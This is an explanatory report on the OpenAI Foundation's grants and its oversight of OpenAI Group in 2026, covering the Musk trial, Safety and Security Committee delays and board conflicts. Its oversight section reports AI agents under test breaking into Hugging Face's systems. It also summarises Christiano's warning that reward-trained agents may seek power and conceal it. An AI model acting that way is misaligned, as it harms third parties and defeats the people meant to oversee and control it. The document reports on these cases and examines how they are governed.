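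The jobs area became a program called Economic Futures. In May 2026, Divya Siddarth and Zaremba committed an initial $250 million to it in *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*. They want better measurement of how AI changes work and who gains from it, since official statistics can miss benefits that come as free digital services instead of wages. They plan to support people who lose jobs, for instance with expanded insurance against lost wages, and they doubt that retraining alone will be enough. They also want to test ideas for a future in which wages make up a much smaller part of people's income, such as public wealth funds modeled on Norway's and Alaska's.

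They expected to announce the first initiatives later in the year. By October, however, the Foundation's home page listed only three priority programs, and jobs was not among them. The Foundation seems to have moved the work into AI resilience. Its job advertisement *Head of Econ Lab* lists "the future of the economy" as part of that program and repeats the $250 million commitment. The Foundation hasn't said whether the $250 million now counts toward the $25 billion.

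Civil society was the third program on the home page. In August, Makanju's *AI for Civil Society and Philanthropy* announced a $100 million commitment to the Common Health Coalition, a large American health collaborative. Its first goal is to double hepatitis C cure rates in Alabama, Illinois, Louisiana and Massachusetts. A highly effective cure has existed for more than a decade, yet two-thirds of Americans with the disease remain untreated. The coalition plans to use AI to search patient records for people who have dropped out of care, so that staff can contact them.

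### How much had gone out by December 2026

The best available total comes secondhand from IT之家, which reported on 4 December that the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grant commitments over the previous eight months and had paid several hundred million dollars. Another Chinese report, 钛媒体's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, attributes these figures to the Foundation's new tax return. That is doubtful, because the return covers 2025 and the eight months began around April 2026. The figures more likely come from a statement by the Foundation.

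The major sums announced since April come to less than $1 billion:

| Program | Announced in 2026 | Amount | Stage when announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for Alzheimer's | April | over $100 million | Finalizing grants |
| People-First AI Fund, last 2025 grants | Spring | $9.5 million | Awarded |
| Economic Futures | May | $250 million | Pledged |
| AI resilience | June | over $130 million | Finalizing grants |
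| Common Health Coalition | August | $100 million | Committed to one recipient |
| Public Data for Health | September | over $125 million | Initial grants |
| People-First AI Fund, 2026 round | October | $50 million | Awarded |

These amounts add up to about $765 million, or $515 million without the Economic Futures pledge. The reported $1 billion is plausible, because several of them are minimums and the Foundation also announced work on farming, voice technology and city services in the fall. But if the $1 billion includes only grants with a named recipient, the public can't yet see where a large part of the money is going.

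The Foundation reached its target about four months early if "invest" in the March plan meant "approve", but was still some way short of it if the word meant "pay".

### Is $1 billion a lot?

The nonprofit gave $7.6 million in 2024, according to *OpenAI Foundation Just Pledged $1 Billion in Grants* (Almeida, 2026), a post on a grant-software company's blog. Its grants rose more than fivefold in 2025, and the pledged $1 billion would be about 24 times the 2025 total.

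One billion dollars is only 0.6% of the $167 billion in shares and rights that the Foundation held at the end of 2025, and less than 0.4% of what the shares are worth at OpenAI's latest valuation. Those holdings made the Foundation the largest charity in the United States by assets, ahead of the Gates Foundation. US private foundations must generally distribute about 5% of their investment assets each year, which would be roughly $8.4 billion on $167 billion. Spending that much each year would use up the entire $25 billion pledge in three years, compared with twenty-five years at $1 billion a year.

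The rule does not apply to the Foundation because it files its tax returns as a public charity, a category with no general minimum payout. Public charities usually qualify by drawing support from many donors or from government, while private foundations typically depend on one family or company. Private foundation status would also be a serious problem for an organization whose purpose is to control OpenAI, because a private foundation and its insiders together generally may not own more than 20% of a company's voting stock.

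The Foundation also has to turn unlisted shares into cash before it can make grants from them, and it has not explained how it does this. It could sell shares to investors in a funding round or borrow against them, and it could also accept cash gifts. It must have raised cash in 2025, because the grants it awarded that year far exceeded its total assets at the start of the year. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, selling enough shares to fund the $1 billion plan would reduce its stake in the company by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

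### Criticism of the giving

Not For Private Gain approved of the Foundation's choice of causes and called several of its hires promising, but in September 2026 it criticized the Foundation for moving too slowly. The Foundation made its first full-time hires nearly five months after the recapitalization and planned to spend less than 1% of its wealth in a year. The group found this especially odd because Sam Altman had said he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. If OpenAI's leaders believe that, money spent preparing for AGI is most valuable in the months before it arrives.

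The OpenAI Foundation wrote in August that it was "well on our way" to the $1 billion goal. It said its team was still small and was hiring for more than 20 roles, including someone to build the systems for making grants on this scale. The small team is a reasonable explanation for the slow first year, since a few people can't carefully give away $8 billion.

There is also a financial argument for waiting to spend. OpenAI's share price has more than doubled since the recapitalization, so $1 billion of shares kept in October 2025 would now be worth over $2 billion. But the price could also fall, and the argument is weak for AI resilience, because a pandemic warning system, for example, is most useful if it exists before the pandemic.

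Not For Private Gain also warns that the Foundation may pay for things OpenAI Group would otherwise have bought. In June 2026 the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to be contributing to the same project from their corporate budgets. If OpenAI Group would otherwise have joined, the Foundation's money saved the company an expense and did no additional good. The company has also done the reverse, paying for work that fits the Foundation's program through its own grants for teenagers and alignment research.

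Many of the Foundation's grants also help organizations adopt AI, which could bring OpenAI new customers. This is less of a concern for the People-First AI Fund, because its grantees are free to choose a competitor's product. The effect of a newer plan to supply grantees with AI itself is less clear. The OpenAI Foundation's *Open roles* advertises for someone to manage the relationship with OpenAI Group and secure model access and tokens, the units in which AI companies usually bill for use. The Foundation already has a right to reasonable free use of the company's models. If it pays for access anyway, some of its charitable spending will become OpenAI's revenue.

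The Foundation's general answer is that it is a separate nonprofit that "operates independently" of the company. It is a separate legal entity and its program staff work independently, but almost all of its directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board, and Taylor chairs both boards.

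## How the Foundation oversaw OpenAI in 2026

The Foundation announces its grants but discloses little about how it supervises OpenAI Group. Some of the best evidence comes from sworn testimony in a lawsuit that tried to undo OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company.

### The Musk v. Altman trial

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and put $38 million into it in its first years. He later accused Sam Altman and Altman's top deputy of turning to moneymaking behind his back, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Capital Brief (2026) reported that Musk wanted more than $180 billion in damages, the removal of Altman and OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and the reversal of the conversion.

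On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. It concluded that he had known about the conduct he complained of as early as 2021, and that the three-year time limit had run out before he filed in 2024. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day and dismissed the claims.

PBS reported that Musk vowed to appeal, but it is unclear whether he has. An appeal would be hard to win, because appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact. Gonzalez Rogers said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding in this case, according to Fortune (2026).

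OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, said the jury had found Musk's claims to be "stories, not facts", but the Daily Journal reported that the jurors never decided whether OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit mission. The verdict left the October 2025 structure in place.

The trial produced the clearest public evidence that the SSC uses its powers. On 12 May its chair, Zico Kolter, testified that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay" of models. He said the committee had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for more information before its final review. He reported no pushback from the company.

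Not For Private Gain found this encouraging, but pointed out that the public doesn't know when or why the SSC stepped in. The SSC is older than the recapitalization, so one or both of the formal requests may predate the October 2025 agreements. The length of the delays also matters, because holding back a finished model for three months would show that the committee can cost the company money, whereas waiting three days for a missing test result is routine.

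Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, was asked in testimony whether the nonprofit had people dedicated to AI safety research. He answered that the company "does AI research and ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain objected that this description leaves out the Foundation's duty to oversee the company. Taylor's answer was partly fair, since the question was about research, but the SSC exists to check the company's own assurances of safety.

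### The Hugging Face incident

On 21 July, OpenAI announced that David Vélez and Robin Vince were joining both boards. The same day, it disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for open-source AI.

OpenAI's staff had earlier chances to alert the SSC. On 27 June they linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping the tests "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company fixed it and resumed testing three days later. Not For Private Gain concluded that the incident was foreseeable and avoidable. By September, OpenAI had not said whether anyone told the SSC about these warning signs. The committee almost certainly didn't know about the break-in as it happened, because OpenAI itself took about a week to realize its agents were responsible.

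It is also unclear whether the SSC could have blocked the decision to resume testing. The committee was entitled to know about the tests because it oversees how OpenAI develops models as well as how it releases them, but its explicit power to halt covers only releases.

OpenAI said the SSC would oversee the company's investigation. The company published a technical report on 26 August, and the research organizations METR and Redwood Research published a brief independent investigation the same day. OpenAI had not explained what the SSC's oversight involved, such as whether it questioned staff or required any changes. The SSC was also an awkward choice to oversee the investigation, since a thorough one would have to examine whether the SSC's own supervision had failed.

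Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents when Christiano joined the board in September. OpenAI did not respond when TechCrunch asked what Kolter thought of the company's approach to safety, according to InternetUA, a Ukrainian site that carried the report in translation.

Government agencies may find out more about the incident. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment written for the first anniversary of the agreements, notes that the California attorney general's office is investigating it. In October the Federal Trade Commission also demanded that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic hand over documents about safety incidents. The California investigation could have more direct consequences for the Foundation, because the attorney general's office can enforce the memorandum.

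### The release of Astra

In August, OpenAI determined that its next model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level of cyber capability, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. It paused some training and testing until it could meet stricter security requirements, and restarted its largest training run on 28 August. It released Astra in early September.

According to the TechCrunch report, the SSC makes the final decision on such releases, so it presumably approved this one or at least chose not to stop it. OpenAI has not said whether the committee set conditions.

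Not For Private Gain criticized the order in which OpenAI acted, because the Preparedness Framework was supposed to set out safeguards for critical models before any model reached that level. OpenAI had last updated the framework in April 2025, although it calls for a review at least once a year. The text still didn't mention that the SSC belongs to the Foundation or that the committee can halt a release. OpenAI promised an update in August, after the incident.

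In May 2026, OpenAI published a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's AI safety law and European rules. California can fine OpenAI up to $1 million for each violation of this policy. It is narrower than the Preparedness Framework and mostly covers models that OpenAI has released to outside users. The Preparedness Framework also covers models used inside the company, and it commits OpenAI to stop developing a model that reaches the critical level until it has suitable safeguards. Those commitments are not in the policy that California can enforce, so the SSC may be the main body able to hold OpenAI to them.

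### Not For Private Gain's review

In early September, Not For Private Gain compared OpenAI's conduct with 20 provisions of the agreements. It rated five compliant and presumed that OpenAI was complying with another eight, mostly because it saw no sign of a breach. It rated three potentially noncompliant and one uncertain, and left two open because their deadlines had not passed. It rated the last, on protecting teenagers, partly compliant. OpenAI had added safeguards, but Florida's attorney general had sued, alleging that they were inadequate.

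The group's main complaint was that the Foundation seemed to lack the people and independence to do its job. The group did not prove that OpenAI had broken any provision. OpenAI does not appear to have answered the review point by point, so its position can only be inferred from its other statements and actions.

Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone was employed to help the SSC's part-time directors oversee the company. The Foundation had hired more people by December, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), but its known program leaders work on grants, so the finding still seems to hold.

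The SSC has no staff of its own, so it depends on the people it is supposed to check for information. It also depends on the company keeping strong safety teams. OpenAI's head of safety systems announced his departure in July, days before the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI Report Card* says the company also dissolved its Preparedness team shortly before the attack.

The Foundation had no chief executive or executive director in early September, and on 1 October its home page had no news of an appointment. A full-time leader could hire staff for the SSC and use the Foundation's right to demand help from the company. That person could also speak for the Foundation when its interests differ from the company's, which is difficult for Taylor because he chairs both boards.

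Vélez runs Nubank and Vince runs BNY, both large enough customers for OpenAI to profile on its website. This conflict of interest is weaker than owning shares in a supplier, because a bank can switch to another AI company and has its own reasons to want safe models. But a customer may want the newest model quickly, and these directors help choose who sits on the SSC.

Their appointments added to an existing problem with the board's independence. Not For Private Gain counted commercial ties to OpenAI or its market for six of the company's nine directors: Altman, Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Vélez and Vince. Taylor's company Sierra, for example, builds chatbots using OpenAI's models, and D'Angelo's Quora is a major customer. The memorandum requires a majority of the company's directors, at least five, to be independent. If all these ties counted against independence, only three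 would qualify.

The agreements let the company's board decide which outside interests compromise a director's independence. Before Vélez and Vince joined, OpenAI described all of the Foundation's directors except Altman as independent. It has not published the standard it uses to judge independence.

The dispute also covers business with companies in which directors own shares. *OpenAI Report Card* cites a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras. Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo held Cerebras equity when the contract was signed, about two months after the agreements. The paper also reports that the House Oversight Committee opened an investigation and that ten state attorneys general asked the federal securities regulator to examine Altman's business dealings.

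### Paul Christiano joins the board

On 9 September the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. This gave it a second director of its own, which Not For Private Gain had recently complained it lacked. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, helped develop the standard method of training models with human feedback, and founded the Alignment Research Center. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

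*Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) argued that AI may soon be able to do AI research without human help. Each improvement would then produce more and better automated researchers, which could speed up the next improvement. Developers also train AI agents to earn as much reward as possible, which might lead an agent to seek power and hide what it is doing. Christiano thought that recent incidents had made this concern more than theoretical, and that building superintelligence without better alignment would mean permanently losing control of it.

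Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic, irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. These figures imply a risk of about 6% a year in the second and third years, if the first passes safely. He stressed that his estimates were subjective beliefs and did not come from a precise model.

He did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but he believed OpenAI could reduce it significantly if the company "rises to the occasion". He wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by behavior and results they can verify.

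*OpenAI Report Card* suggested that Christiano's appointment may have been a public relations move, because it came so soon after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI did benefit from the timing. But Christiano's public warning gives him some leverage, because if he resigned over safety, it would embarrass OpenAI as it prepares to sell shares. The Foundation said its governance was stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions".

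According to the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, Christiano is a director of the Foundation and a non-voting observer on OpenAI Group's board, like Kolter. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards, but the announcement is the better source.

Whether this meets the one-year requirement depends on how literally one reads paragraph 14 of the California Attorney General's memorandum, which refers to a "current" director. OpenAI had also said that a second Foundation director would "transition" to serving only on the Foundation's board. Taken literally, this wording meant that someone already on both boards would leave the company's board, and nobody did. On a more generous reading, the Foundation needed two directors who served only on its board by late October 2026, and it had them about six weeks early. Even *OpenAI Report Card*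 accepts that the appointment met the requirement, "but just barely".

The overlap between the boards is similar under either reading. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors now also sit on the company's board. If one of the existing ten had moved instead, it would have been eight of ten. Either way, the directors who serve on both boards could easily outvote the two who don't, including on who belongs to the SSC. Christiano's expertise probably matters more than his vote, since he can judge for himself whether the company's safety tests are adequate.

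### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Later that month, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had fallen short in alignment tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, gave that explanation and referred to the company's own standards.

It is unclear whether the SSC played a part in the decision. The company may have withdrawn the model before the committee needed to act, or the committee may have asked for more tests, as Kolter said it often did. The prospect of a refusal can also influence managers even if the committee does nothing. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* acknowledged that stricter requirements were slowing the company's releases.

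### The missing annual report

OpenAI Group's first public report on its progress toward the mission was due around the end of October 2026, a year after the recapitalization, but it does not appear to have been published by early December. The memorandum requires a report "at least annually", so OpenAI might argue that it has until the end of the year. Not For Private Gain had expected the report soon after its September review.

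Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to state in the report what counts as a safety and security decision, when the SSC had delayed models, what staff and money it had, and what the company told it before the Hugging Face incident. The group also wanted to know how directors handle conflicts between their two roles and whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyers. The memorandum does not require that much detail, so a report could comply with it and still leave most of these questions unanswered.

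On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it would let Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce examine its models, safeguards and monitoring. Altman had promised in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the program fell far short of that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed, but praised the choice of assessors and noted that OpenAI had admitted them voluntarily. The assessors' findings could help the SSC check what management tells it, but they can't replace staff who answer to the Foundation.

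### What a public listing would change

OpenAI's finance chief told employees in August that the company would go public in 2027 or sooner. The Foundation's right to appoint directors should survive a listing, because it comes from the Class N shares, which OpenAI Group cannot weaken without the Foundation's approval. If any step of the listing needs this approval, Not For Private Gain calls on the Foundation to publish it.

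Issuing new shares would make it slightly easier for investors to remove directors. If the Foundation's stake fell to 20%, removing a director over its opposition would require the votes of about 83% of the other shares, compared with about 86% now.

The SSC's position is less certain because its approval right depends on a separate contract, and OpenAI has not confirmed that the contract will continue after a listing. Public shareholders could also put pressure on the directors in a way the agreements don't address. Delaying a model might lower the share price the same day. Directors are not allowed to consider that when deciding on safety, but those who serve on both boards would notice it.

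A stock market listing could make the Foundation's oversight easier to judge, because US companies selling shares to the public must disclose directors' financial interests, important contracts and the membership of key board committees. Stock exchanges usually require a majority of independent directors, but they exempt companies where one shareholder controls the election of the board. OpenAI Group could probably claim that exemption, which would leave the attorneys general responsible for enforcing the independence requirement.
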